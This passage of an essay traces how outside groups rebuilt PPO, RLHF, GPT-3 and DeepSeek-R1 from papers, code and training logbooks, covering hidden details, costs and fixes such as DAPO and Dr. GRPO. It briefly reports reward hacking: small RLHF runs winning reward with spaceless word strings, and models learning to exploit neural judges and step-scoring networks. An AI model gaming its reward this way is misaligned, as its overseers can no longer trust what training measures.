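They then rewrote PPO from scratch, in single files of 300 to 400 lines, and closely matched the original's scores on several kinds of task. They also wrote down how they looked for mistakes. At the first update in each round, every probability ratio should be exactly 1, and if it isn't, the program has a bug. A version that can't score about 400 on Breakout probably lacks some of the details. Much of this judgment, which an experienced researcher might seem to have only as tacit knowledge, fits in a short list of checks.

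### The same exercise for language models

PPO became important to language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a developer first trains a model on examples written by people. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. Finally, PPO trains the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for behaving too differently from how it did before this step.

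In *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), published by Hugging Face, Huang and others rebuilt OpenAI's 2019 system for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) from its public code. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues then rebuilt a 2020 OpenAI project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and listed 25 details. Many of these concern how the program handles text and have little to do with PPO's formula.

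For example, programs fill short texts to a standard length with a padding symbol, which they ignore in training. Many programmers use the end-of-text symbol as padding. The program then ignores the real end marks too, so the model never learns to stop writing. Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, has to be disabled in PPO. Otherwise the same model gives the same word a different probability each time, and PPO's probability ratios are wrong from the start.

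Where the paper and OpenAI's code seemed to conflict, the team followed the code. They report a small error in the paper, a missing square root in the formula for the reward model's starting weights. This may only be a difference in notation, since the formula is correct if the number is read as a variance rather than a standard deviation. A reader with only the paper could easily have chosen the wrong interpretation.

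They had to guess two details. The 2020 project trained on a million attempted summaries but had only 116,722 posts in its training set, so they assumed that it had gone through the posts repeatedly. They also suspected that OpenAI had given a fixed score of −1 to any summary without an end mark, because the older project did so and OpenAI's finished model always ended its summaries properly.

They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion weights, using four seeds for each size. They reproduced the trend from OpenAI's project, in which larger models wrote better summaries, rather than a particular score. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, rated the best 6.9-billion-weight model's summaries above human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The two larger models also beat a model OpenAI had released, but that model had only 1.3 billion weights, so the comparison is not like for like.

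Two of the runs with the smallest model earned higher rewards than the others by writing strings of words with no spaces between them. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time, so someone watching only the reward would have mistaken these failed runs for the best ones.

### What has changed since

The 2024 recipe still includes value clipping, four years after two studies found that it either didn't help or hurt performance. Those studies used simulated robots, so it may help with language models, but Huang and colleagues did not test it separately. They were trying to match OpenAI's work, and copying the detail was safer than testing whether it mattered. The builders of the TEA laser faced the same choice over how precisely to machine their electrodes.

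Some developers switched from PPO to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that trains a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO needs no separate reward model and no new answers during training, whereas PPO typically has to keep three or four models in memory at once. This makes DPO easier for outsiders to get working, and many of the details PPO needs no longer apply. But DPO may be less accurate. When Huang and colleagues trained a DPO model and an ordinary reward model on the same comparisons, the DPO model was worse at predicting which summary people preferred, at all three model sizes.

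Later methods keep parts of PPO. GRPO has no value network, so it has no value clipping. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes removing the clipping of the ratio, which was the original paper's main idea.

The documentation has also improved. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* lists value clipping as one of two options, so a detail that readers once had to find in the code is now in a paper. In *Lecture 4* of a public course on post-training, Lambert teaches students how to turn the mathematics of PPO and GRPO into a working program.

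### What the code could and couldn't supply

OpenAI did not withhold most of the details missing from the PPO paper, since it had published the code that contained them. Some of these details may not have existed when Schulman and colleagues wrote the paper, because the later studies examined a version of the code that OpenAI had rewritten and revised afterwards, and no paper recorded those changes.

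Outsiders recovered the details by reading the code and running experiments, apparently without help from PPO's authors. They had some connection to OpenAI's work, since Andrychowicz had earlier co-written an OpenAI paper on robot hands and Huang's team learned a few things from public discussions of the code on GitHub. But nobody seems to have needed a week in OpenAI's offices, as the Glasgow physicists needed their week in Moscow. Almost five years passed between the first release of the code and the list of 37 details, although people were using OpenAI's own version throughout.

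Talking to the authors might not have saved much of that time. One of the 37 details makes the program press the fire button at the start of an Atari game, because some games don't begin until the player does. Huang's team found no paper that described it, and judging by the discussions they read, nobody at OpenAI or DeepMind knew where it came from.

The code also didn't show which details mattered, and the people who developed PPO may not have known either. They had tested clipping, seen a large effect, and written their paper about it. Other people's experiments, including those quarter of a million training runs, later showed how much of the performance came from details such as the size of the starting weights in one layer.

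## How other groups rebuilt GPT-3 between 2020 and 2022

Anyone rebuilding PPO could read OpenAI's code, but OpenAI did not release the training software or the weights for GPT-3, a language model it described in a long paper in May 2020. The paper gave the model's size (175 billion weights), layout, learning rate and sources of training text. Outsiders could use the model only by sending it text over the internet.

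In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier traced how other developers caught up with GPT-3. His case studies draw on papers, a public database of training runs and correspondence with people who had worked on large models. He defines diffusion as acquiring something that AI research has already produced elsewhere, such as a trained model, a dataset or an insight. Making an equivalent also counts, such as training a new model that does the same job.

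Cottier calls a model a replication only if someone trained it from scratch to the same design and it scores within 2% of the original on the same tests. He calls it incremental research if the developer changes the method a little and gets a comparable or better model. He left out theft and leaks because he knew of no case.

### Twelve models in 27 months

Cottier calls a model GPT-3-like if it learned to predict the next piece of text, uses all its weights on every piece (some designs use only a fraction at a time), and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. GPT-3 itself took about 3.1 × 10²³. The threshold measures effort, not ability, and he thought one of the models that passed it, Google's LaMDA-PT, was probably worse than GPT-3. By September 2022 he had found twelve besides the original:

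| Developer | Model | Weights (billions) | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver (South Korea) | HyperCLOVA | 204 | May 2021 |
| AI21 Labs (Israel) | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | 178 | August 2021 |
| Google | LaMDA-PT | 137 | September 2021 |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | October 2021 |
| Inspur (China) | Yuan 1.0 | 245 | October 2021 |
| DeepMind | Gopher | 280 | December 2021 |
| Baidu (China) | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | 260 | December 2021 |
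| DeepMind | Chinchilla | 70 | March 2022 |
| Google | PaLM | 540 | April 2022 |
| Meta | OPT-175B | 175 | May 2022 |
| BigScience | BLOOM | 176 | July 2022 |
| Tsinghua University (China) | GLM-130B | 130 | August 2022 |

The order is misleading for Gopher, which DeepMind finished training in December 2020, only seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not disclose for a year. Cottier is 90% confident that Gopher was the first model to outperform GPT-3.

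Most of these developers wanted a larger model than GPT-3, or one for Korean or Chinese, rather than a copy. Cottier knew of only two groups that set out to replicate it. One was EleutherAI, an independent research collective, which got as far as a model with 20 billion weights in February 2022. The other was Meta, which published OPT-175B 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. Researchers had to apply for OPT-175B's weights. BLOOM, released two months later, was the first model of this kind that anyone could download.

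It is doubtful that either OPT-175B or BLOOM was equivalent to GPT-3. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) reported in *OPT* that Meta's OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten standard language tasks and did worse on three. It fell further behind when the question came with worked examples. Cottier accepted it as a replication because its average score was about 2% lower than GPT-3's, right at the limit he had set. But people who used it complained that it was much worse in practice, and in January 2023 he added a note that both models were very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall. By that standard, it took longer than 26 months for a model equal to GPT-3 to become freely downloadable.

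### What it cost

Cottier estimated what OpenAI and Meta had each spent, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
| All computing, including trial runs | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| From start of project to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

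Meta's final run was about seven times cheaper, mostly because it used newer chips that could be up to six times more efficient for this work. The second row is less certain than the first because Cottier calculated it by multiplying the cost of the final run by about three, a factor based on his own intuition and one expert's opinion. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* puts the cost of experiments at up to ten times that of the final model in some cases.

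These prices are out of date. Cottier calculated in 2022 that a smaller model trained on more text could match GPT-3 for less than $1 million on rented chips. With today's chips and better training data, the cost is probably in the tens of thousands of dollars.

### Two months in Meta's logbook

Meta also released the 114-page logbook that its engineers kept while training OPT-175B. The logbook is the best evidence of what they could not have learned from the GPT-3 paper, which gives a smooth learning-rate schedule and doesn't describe any breakdowns.

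According to the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a bug in the code that splits each calculation across several chips wasted some early tuning runs before the main run. Trials with a smaller model exposed serious problems in the dataset, but settings that worked at that size did not always suit the large model. The team started a full-scale run, number 11, but abandoned it for a new series, number 12, after its measurements showed major problems.

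That series ran on 992 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, with eight in each machine. All of them work on the same calculation, so one broken machine can stop the whole job. Hardware failures forced Zhang and colleagues to restart by hand at least 35 times in two months. Each time they paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. They replaced more than 100 machines, almost as many as the job used at once, and estimated that the run also restarted automatically more than 70 times.

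nharada, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, called the logbook the "true secret sauce" because people rarely publish such tricks. Another reader there quoted an entry in which the cloud provider accidentally deleted the entire cluster.

The other recurring problem was what engineers call divergence. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, should fall during training, but several times it shot up instead. Meta's team found that they could usually rescue the run by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate.

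They then used two measurements to decide how far back to go. The first was the loss scale. OPT-175B stored its weights as 16-bit numbers, which save memory but round very small values to zero. To avoid this, the program multiplies the loss by a large factor before calculating the adjustments to the weights, then divides the adjustments by that factor. It reduces the factor whenever the results are too large to store, so a factor falling towards zero is a warning sign. The second measurement was the size of the signals in the model's last layer, which jumped when the loss diverged. The team looked for a checkpoint where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the signals shrank.

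They also changed other things during the run:

- Early on, they lowered the cap on the gradient, the quantity that determines each adjustment to the weights, from 1.0 to 0.3. This made training more stable.
- They switched to a simpler procedure for adjusting the weights. Progress soon stalled, so they switched back.
- They reset the loss scale, which rescued the run after some divergences but not all.
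- They moved to a newer version of Nvidia's training software, which ran faster and kept the signals smaller.

As a result, the learning rate did not follow the smooth curve Meta had planned. Instead, the people on duty shaped it through a series of judgments. Much of that judgment was easy to write down, like the checks in the list of PPO details. Meta's paper gives the two rules for choosing a checkpoint in a single sentence. It is harder to say in advance how much to lower the rate, or when to leave a run alone.

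Gaps in the GPT-3 paper didn't cause all of the instability, though. That paper gives a peak learning rate of 0.00006 for the largest model, while Meta's gives twice that, 0.00012. The two rates aren't strictly comparable because Meta used a different amount of text per step, but some of the later cuts may have brought Meta's learning rate closer to the one OpenAI had already published.

The interruptions were expensive but not ruinous. Glenn Lockwood's *OPT-175B* dates the run from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, although one of the run's leaders described it as 56 days. At the speed Meta reported, the calculation needed about 33 days, so Lockwood estimates that the job ran for only 52% to 59% of the time. Zhu, Sun and colleagues used the same logbook in *Characterizing GPU Memory Errors* and attributed 18 of 54 days to errors. The engineers estimated that idle machines cost $2,500 an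 hour. At that rate, the 23 to 30 extra days would have cost $1.4 million to $1.8 million, roughly as much as Cottier's estimate for the whole final run.

### BLOOM had a calmer run

BigScience, the group behind BLOOM, was an open collaboration of academic and industry researchers, organised largely by the company Hugging Face. French research agencies gave it €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer, where it used 384 GPUs for three and a half months. It also published its training notes.

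BigScience did much of its learning beforehand, in trial runs of models with 13 billion and 104 billion weights. Its notes from those runs, *Lessons learned*, list remedies for divergence that have to be in place before training starts. One concerns the starting weights, whose standard deviation should be

√(2 / (5 × *h*))

where *h* is the width of the model's layers. For the larger trial model, *h* was 11,600, which gives about 0.006. The notes say this made a huge difference to stability, and credit the formula to an earlier paper on a related type of model.

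Meta also used 0.006 for the size of the starting weights. Its team took the number from a script that Nvidia had posted for training a model of GPT-3's size. The other group had worked the setting out from the literature and experiments, whereas Meta copied it along with the code, as someone might copy the frame that held up the laser's capacitor. The size of the starting weights had also been one of the details that mattered most in PPO.

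sam.onl (2026), a talk that compares several of these runs, lists frequent loss spikes for BLOOM. That description seems to fit the trial runs better. BigScience's own paper on BLOOM reports a single spike in the final run, from which the model quickly recovered, and only one or two failed GPUs a week. Its researchers suspected that the 16-bit number format in their trial runs, the same one Meta used, had caused many of the divergences. For BLOOM they switched to a format that takes up the same space but can hold much larger and smaller numbers.

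Training at this scale therefore did not require constant interventions like Meta's. BigScience had a steadier cluster and a better number format, and needed far fewer. But it had found some of its remedies by letting earlier models fail, which it had the computing time to do. Tsinghua's team, training GLM-130B in the same year, also had spikes that became more frequent during the run.

Later teams automated much of the repair work. According to sam.onl, Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 newer GPUs had 419 failures in 54 days, and software handled 99% of them. Per GPU per day, that is about a quarter of the rate of restarts on OPT-175B. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), a guide for practitioners, calls public logbooks some of the best sources on instability and includes both Meta's and BigScience's.

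### Knowledge, money or interest?

Cottier concluded that the cost of computing held other groups back most, followed by the difficulty of finding engineers who could train models at this scale. He estimated that a typical project spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, with a 90% range of 3 to 81. He is 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from a machine learning company with more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership that included one.

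Salaries are a poor measure of how scarce a skill is, as Cottier acknowledges. A handful of people may cost little compared with the chips and still be impossible to hire. He also estimated how far a team could make up for missing know-how by spending more on computing. He thought only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 with about $2 million for computing, because they would have had to get almost everything right the first time. With $10 million, a team could pay for more failed attempts. It might then need only about four people with a combined two years of experience training models with at least a billion weights. This is a rough model, and he puts 70% confidence in it.

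EleutherAI is the clearest case of a group that lacked money. CoreWeave, a cloud company, lent it GPUs for free, but not enough to train a model of GPT-3's size. Sid Black, who did the most work on EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter model, estimated a 40% to 50% chance that the team already had the skills to train one that large. Cottier thought this was probably too high, since the team never dealt with the problems of a larger training run.

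Released code made the expertise easier to acquire. OpenAI had not published or explained the software it used to train GPT-3. Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* describes how Nvidia released Megatron-LM, a free program for spreading a language model over many GPUs, which replaced some of the missing software. Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience all built on it. Black found Megatron-LM frustrating to extend but very fast, and was glad to have it.

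DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data. Cottier thinks they had not fully grasped how useful a model like GPT-3 would be, or how predictably models improved with size. He estimates that GPT-3 brought forward their work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% range of one to eighteen months. For them, the most valuable information in the GPT-3 paper may have been that the model worked, as it was for the physicists with their sapphire.

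People carried some of the know-how too. Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. He told Cottier that DeepMind began scaling up language models soon afterwards, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". We can't tell from this how much of DeepMind's seven months was due to him. Cottier's list may also understate how much know-how moved with people, because it covers only models that became public. It omits Anthropic, which several of GPT-3's developers founded in 2021.

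Most of Meta's 23 months passed before its project began. If the project took 78 days and ended on 6 January 2022, it began in late October 2021, almost 17 months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta published about four months after the project ended. Its researchers used some of the 17 months to prepare by training smaller models, and Nvidia's software and the available chips improved in the meantime. But once Meta committed to the project, 11 people did the work in less than three months. The breakdowns and divergences in the logbook, which look much like missing know-how, added about one month.

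Meta's model was probably worse than GPT-3, so the delay doesn't capture everything that Meta failed to learn. Cottier did not consider data an obstacle, partly because he thought the raw text for GPT-3 had cost less than $1 million to produce. But a team also has to know which text to keep. Zhang and colleagues dropped parts of a large public collection, partly because those parts made a small test model unstable. They guessed that Google's PaLM had done better than their model mainly because its training data was better and more varied.

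## From OpenAI's o1 to DeepSeek-R1 and its open reproductions

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and published far less about it than it had about GPT-3. o1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, checks its steps, and starts again when an approach fails. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning but withheld the method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with scores similar to o1's. It also released R1's weights and a paper that explained much but not all of the training, and other groups tried to reproduce the results.

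### What outsiders could infer about o1

The announcement, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), is a web page with no technical paper behind it. A competitor could still learn several things from it:

- Reinforcement learning on a large scale can teach a language model to reason at length, and OpenAI found the process "highly data-efficient".
- Scores rose smoothly as OpenAI trained the model for longer, and also as the model spent longer on each question.
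- The gain was large. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%.
- Repeated attempts still helped. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and letting a trained scoring function choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%.
- The finished model corrected its own mistakes, broke hard steps into easier ones and changed its approach when stuck. OpenAI published a few chains of thought as examples.

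Users of o1 saw only a summary of its reasoning. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full text. It also wanted to monitor the model's unedited thoughts for signs of manipulation.

The biggest gap in what OpenAI disclosed was how it decided which reasoning to reward, so outsiders guessed. *o1 a technical primer* concluded that o1 used no separate search program and had learned to search for solutions within its chain of thought. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers thought OpenAI had trained o1 on step-by-step reasoning written by people, partly because OpenAI researchers had described that kind of training in 2023. DeepSeek later got similar results by rewarding little more than a correct final answer.

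The first rivals appeared within three months. In November 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, and DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online. Google followed with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in December, Moonshot AI with Kimi k1.5 in January 2025, and xAI with Grok 3 in February. QwQ had caught up with o1-preview, the version OpenAI first released, in competition mathematics but not in science. By DeepSeek's measurements, QwQ solved 50% of the AIME problems, against the 45% OpenAI had reported for o1-preview, but it scored only 54.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 73.3% for o1-preview.

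R1 came out on 20 January 2025, just over four months after the o1 announcement. It solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, compared with the 79.2% that OpenAI reported for the December version of o1. R1 scored about four points lower than o1 on the science questions.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1's reinforcement learning algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). DeepSeek's researchers had published it in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, in a paper about mathematics. Instead of using a value network as PPO does, GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer with the others. The advantage of answer *i* is

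*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of all the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

where *r*ᵢ is the reward for that answer. Suppose the model answers a question four times and gets it right only the first time, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The first answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each of the others has −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. Training makes the text of the first answer more likely and the text of the other three less likely. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

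GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, and adds a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

DeepSeek first used GRPO to train an experimental model, R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had only been pre-trained. They instructed it to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between special markers. A simple program checked mathematical answers against the correct ones and ran the model's code on test cases. The model also earned a reward for using the markers properly. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network as the judge because it had found that a model in a long training run may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

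Over thousands of training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands (a token is a word or part of a word), and it rechecked its work more often. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages.

To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it in four stages:

1. It collected thousands of readable examples of long reasoning and trained the base model to imitate them. Many began as correct solutions from R1-Zero, which human annotators and another DeepSeek model rewrote in a more natural style.
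2. It ran reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding, science and logic problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. This reward slightly lowered the scores, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the results easier to read.
3. It had the resulting model answer many questions several times and kept only the correct answers, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and trained the base model again on the combined set.
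4. It ran reinforcement learning once more. This time it also used reward models that judged whether answers were helpful and harmless.

The paper also describes two methods that DeepSeek tried without success. One was to reward each step of the reasoning, much as the observers in CSET's account supposed OpenAI had done. The researchers struggled to define a step and to tell whether an unfinished argument was correct, and the model learned to exploit the network that scored the steps. The other was tree search, which DeepMind's Go programs had used to explore possible moves. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and the researchers couldn't train a network to judge partial answers well enough to guide the search. Researchers rarely publish failures like these, and reading about them could save a competitor months.

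The January paper gave few of the settings and little about the training questions. DeepSeek added many of these details when it revised the paper for the journal Nature, which published it in September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company clarified technical details, including the kinds of data it had used, in response to the referees. The training data described in the revised version included 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 coding problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, but DeepSeek still did not release them. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, a critic complained that the main text described the training data in one sentence, although the paper came with 83 pages of supplementary material.

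The revision also compares GRPO with PPO on mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when DeepSeek left one setting at 0.95, the default in most public programs, but came close when DeepSeek changed it to 1. Someone who had tried PPO only with the default could easily have concluded that the algorithm was unsuitable.

The base model cost about $6 million to train, and the additional training that turned it into R1 cost the equivalent of $294,000. The $6 million covers only the final training run. Outside experts think DeepSeek spent much more on computing in total, with some estimates near half a billion dollars.

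### Did people carry the method from OpenAI?

Someone who had worked at OpenAI could have taken the method to DeepSeek. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers, including the R1 paper. They used a public research catalogue to find affiliations for 201 of the 223 authors. Of these, 111 had only been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year. Their list of American institutions does not include OpenAI.

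The catalogue takes affiliations from publications, so it would miss anyone who had worked at OpenAI without publishing. It also seems to merge researchers who share a name. The list includes Pfizer, a fuel-cell manufacturer and a children's hospital, where so many language model researchers are unlikely to have worked. These errors would probably exaggerate the authors' foreign ties rather than hide a job at OpenAI. But the data can't rule out a private conversation, and some of the laser builders learned a good deal from a telephone call.

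Zegart and Johnston describe the return of researchers from the United States as a one-way transfer of knowledge to China. That transfer may help explain why DeepSeek had such capable staff, but it doesn't explain how they learned a method OpenAI was keeping secret, since most of the American institutions were universities and most of the stays were short.

Know-how moved through people most clearly inside DeepSeek. Zegart and Johnston found 31 people who had contributed to all five papers. Four of them were the core contributors to a coding model that DeepSeek released in June 2024, and later to R1 as well. Three of those four had co-written the paper that introduced GRPO, so DeepSeek had the algorithm, and several of the people who developed it, before OpenAI released o1. In a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, Johnston and Zegart found that 31 people had contributed to all seven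 of the company's main papers, the latest from April 2026.

### Did R1 learn from OpenAI's outputs?

In late January 2025 David Sacks, the Trump administration's adviser on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Fortune (2025) noted that Sacks gave no details. Press reports that month suggested that OpenAI researchers suspected the same.

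DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of the Nature paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American. They acknowledged that they had trained the base model on web text, which contains answers that other people had generated with AI and posted.

The suspicion was reasonable. Distillation works well, DeepSeek used it on its own smaller models, and outsiders can't inspect R1's training data. DeepSeek's denial, as reported, covers only reasoning examples. For tasks such as writing and answering factual questions, R1's third training stage reused some of the training data from DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier general-purpose model. If V3 had learned from OpenAI's models, R1 would have inherited some of what it learned, and the denial could still be true.

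However, OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected them by querying the model. It could have collected o1's final answers and summaries, or the outputs of older OpenAI models, but these would have taught R1 less about how to reason.

Scientific American asked two outside experts about the reply. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found it as convincing as anything a publication could offer. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who had reviewed the paper for Nature, could not completely rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI examples, but thought other groups' replication attempts suggested that the recipe worked well enough without them.

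Those replications show only what DeepSeek could have done. They also don't rule out that OpenAI's outputs reached them indirectly, because most of them started from Alibaba's Qwen models, whose full training data is also unpublished. On the public evidence, DeepSeek probably did not need OpenAI's reasoning text to build R1, and nobody has shown that it used any. Whether its earlier models learned from OpenAI's ordinary answers is still an open question.

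### What the R1 paper left out

DeepSeek had also run a smaller experiment that outsiders could repeat. It applied R1-Zero's method to Qwen2.5-32B, a pre-trained model with 32 billion weights that anyone could download, and reported a score of 47% on AIME. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, tried to match this score. They worked mainly at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and Tsinghua University. Their first run, with plain GRPO, scored 30%. They then made five changes, one after another:

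| Version | Score on AIME | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% | – |
| Ignore answers cut off by the length limit | 36% | 6 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% | 2 |
| Penalise very long answers gradually | 41% | 3 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42% | 1 |
| Skip questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50% | 8 |

The first and third changes concern answer length. Training cuts off answers that reach a length limit, and by default Yu's team penalized these as if they were wrong. The model might have been reasoning well when it reached the limit, so the penalty could discourage good reasoning. Training became much more stable when the team ignored cut-off answers. The team later added a penalty that rose from zero at 16,384 tokens to its full size at 20,480.

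The second change addressed a side effect of clipping. With the usual setting of 0.2, training stops raising the probability of a token that starts at 1% once it reaches 1.2%, while a token that starts at 90% can rise almost to certainty. Common choices crowded out rare ones until the model's answers to a question were nearly identical, which left training with little to compare. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 0.28 and kept the lower one at 0.2.

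The fourth change affected how the program averages over an answer, and the last dealt with questions that contribute nothing to training under GRPO. Yu's team sampled 16 answers to each question. As the model improved, it answered more questions correctly all 16 times, so a growing share of each batch had no effect. The team discarded these questions, along with those the model always got wrong, and kept sampling until the batch was full.

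The size of each gain depends on the order in which the team made the changes. The table also gives one score per version, without a range across random seeds, so a gain of one or two points may be luck. The total improvement of 20 points is too large to dismiss as luck. The final run also needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek's.

Yu and colleagues also found that their checking program sometimes misread answers that contained formulas, so they had a language model rewrite the questions to have whole-number answers. If the answer was 11 − 2√6, for example, the new question gave the form *k* − *m*√*n* and asked for *k* + *m* + *n*, which is 19. They warned that the reward during training often had little relation to the score on new problems. They learned to monitor the length and variety of the answers, and published curves of a healthy run that newcomers can compare with their own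 training logs.

They released their code and about 17,000 questions, which makes theirs a fully open reproduction of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, though not of the pre-training behind the Qwen model. They matched DeepSeek's score but may not have used the same method. They dropped the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which DeepSeek's formula includes. The January paper did not give DeepSeek's clipping setting. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* gives it as 10, which is so high that it hardly restricts increases, so DeepSeek had evidently gone much higher than 0.28.

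Yu's team posted its results on 17 March 2025, eight weeks after R1's release. More than 30 people contributed, and several had just written a paper on why PPO fails with long chains of thought. A less experienced group would probably have needed longer.

### A flaw in GRPO

Four days later, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported a flaw in GRPO itself. When GRPO, as usually written, turns the advantage of a whole answer into an adjustment for each token, it divides by the answer's length. In the earlier example, each wrong answer had an advantage of −0.58. If one of them is 100 tokens long and another 1,000, each token in the longer one gets a tenth of the penalty. The model can therefore reduce the penalty per token by making its wrong answers longer. For correct answers the effect is reversed, and training favours short ones.

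The researchers found that dividing by the standard deviation introduces a second bias. If the model gets a question right 8 times out of 16, the standard deviation is 0.5. If it gets only one answer right, the standard deviation is about 0.24, and dividing by the smaller number roughly doubles the question's influence. Very hard and very easy questions therefore count for more than the others.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". In tests on a model with 1.5 billion weights, accuracy stayed about the same, but wrong answers became much shorter. DeepSeek had treated R1-Zero's growing answers as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer. Liu and colleagues argue that some of this growth may have come from the GRPO formula.

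Researchers disagree about how much the length bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effects of right and wrong answers roughly cancel in plain GRPO, and that the bias does more harm in a later variant of GRPO. Yu's team had changed the same part of the calculation by counting all tokens equally, and gained only one point, although training became more stable.

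The flaw had also spread through shared code. Liu and colleagues checked five public programs for training language models with PPO, and all five divided by the answer's length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers had carried the step over from pre-training, where the division is harmless because every piece of text has the same length. Anyone who used these programs unknowingly inherited the error, so copied code can spread mistakes as well as useful settings, like the one that passed from Nvidia to Meta.

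The team also questioned what reinforcement learning had taught the models. R1-Zero often stopped to reconsider its work, which had attracted a lot of attention, especially a passage in which it wrote of an "aha moment". Because DeepSeek had released the base model's weights, Liu and colleagues could run it themselves. They found that it already wrote "Aha!" and "wait", and went back over its work, before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did this more often, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate when it did.

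The Qwen models were even better prepared. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38% on five mathematics tests when the researchers gave it only the questions, but 0% when they added the instructions DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero. Training that started with those instructions would show a large improvement, but much of it would only restore an ability the model already had. By contrast, a small Llama model from Meta barely improved under the same kind of training until the researchers gave it more pre-training on mathematics.

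The recipe no longer needed much compute if the starting model was well chosen. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 27 hours on eight GPUs, and the resulting model scored 43.3% on AIME. They also released their code.

### An existence proof, a partial paper and open weights

OpenAI's announcement showed competitors that reinforcement learning could produce a strong reasoning model, and that longer training and longer thinking would both improve its results. DeepSeek already had an algorithm and an experienced team, and was training a large base model. It may have mainly lacked confidence that the approach deserved a large investment. We can't tell how much sooner R1 arrived because of o1. DeepSeek had been training models on mathematics by reinforcement learning since at least February 2024, and might have built a similar model without o1.

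The R1 paper narrowed the search much further. Its readers learned that a simple check of the final answer was a sufficient reward, and that DeepSeek had given up on two more complicated approaches. Yu and colleagues reached 30% with the published algorithm and had to work out for themselves how to gain the other 17 points of DeepSeek's score. Their findings fit into a table and a few pages of explanation. The missing details were unstated or withheld, not tacit, and the team recovered them without visiting DeepSeek or hiring its staff, as far as anyone knows.

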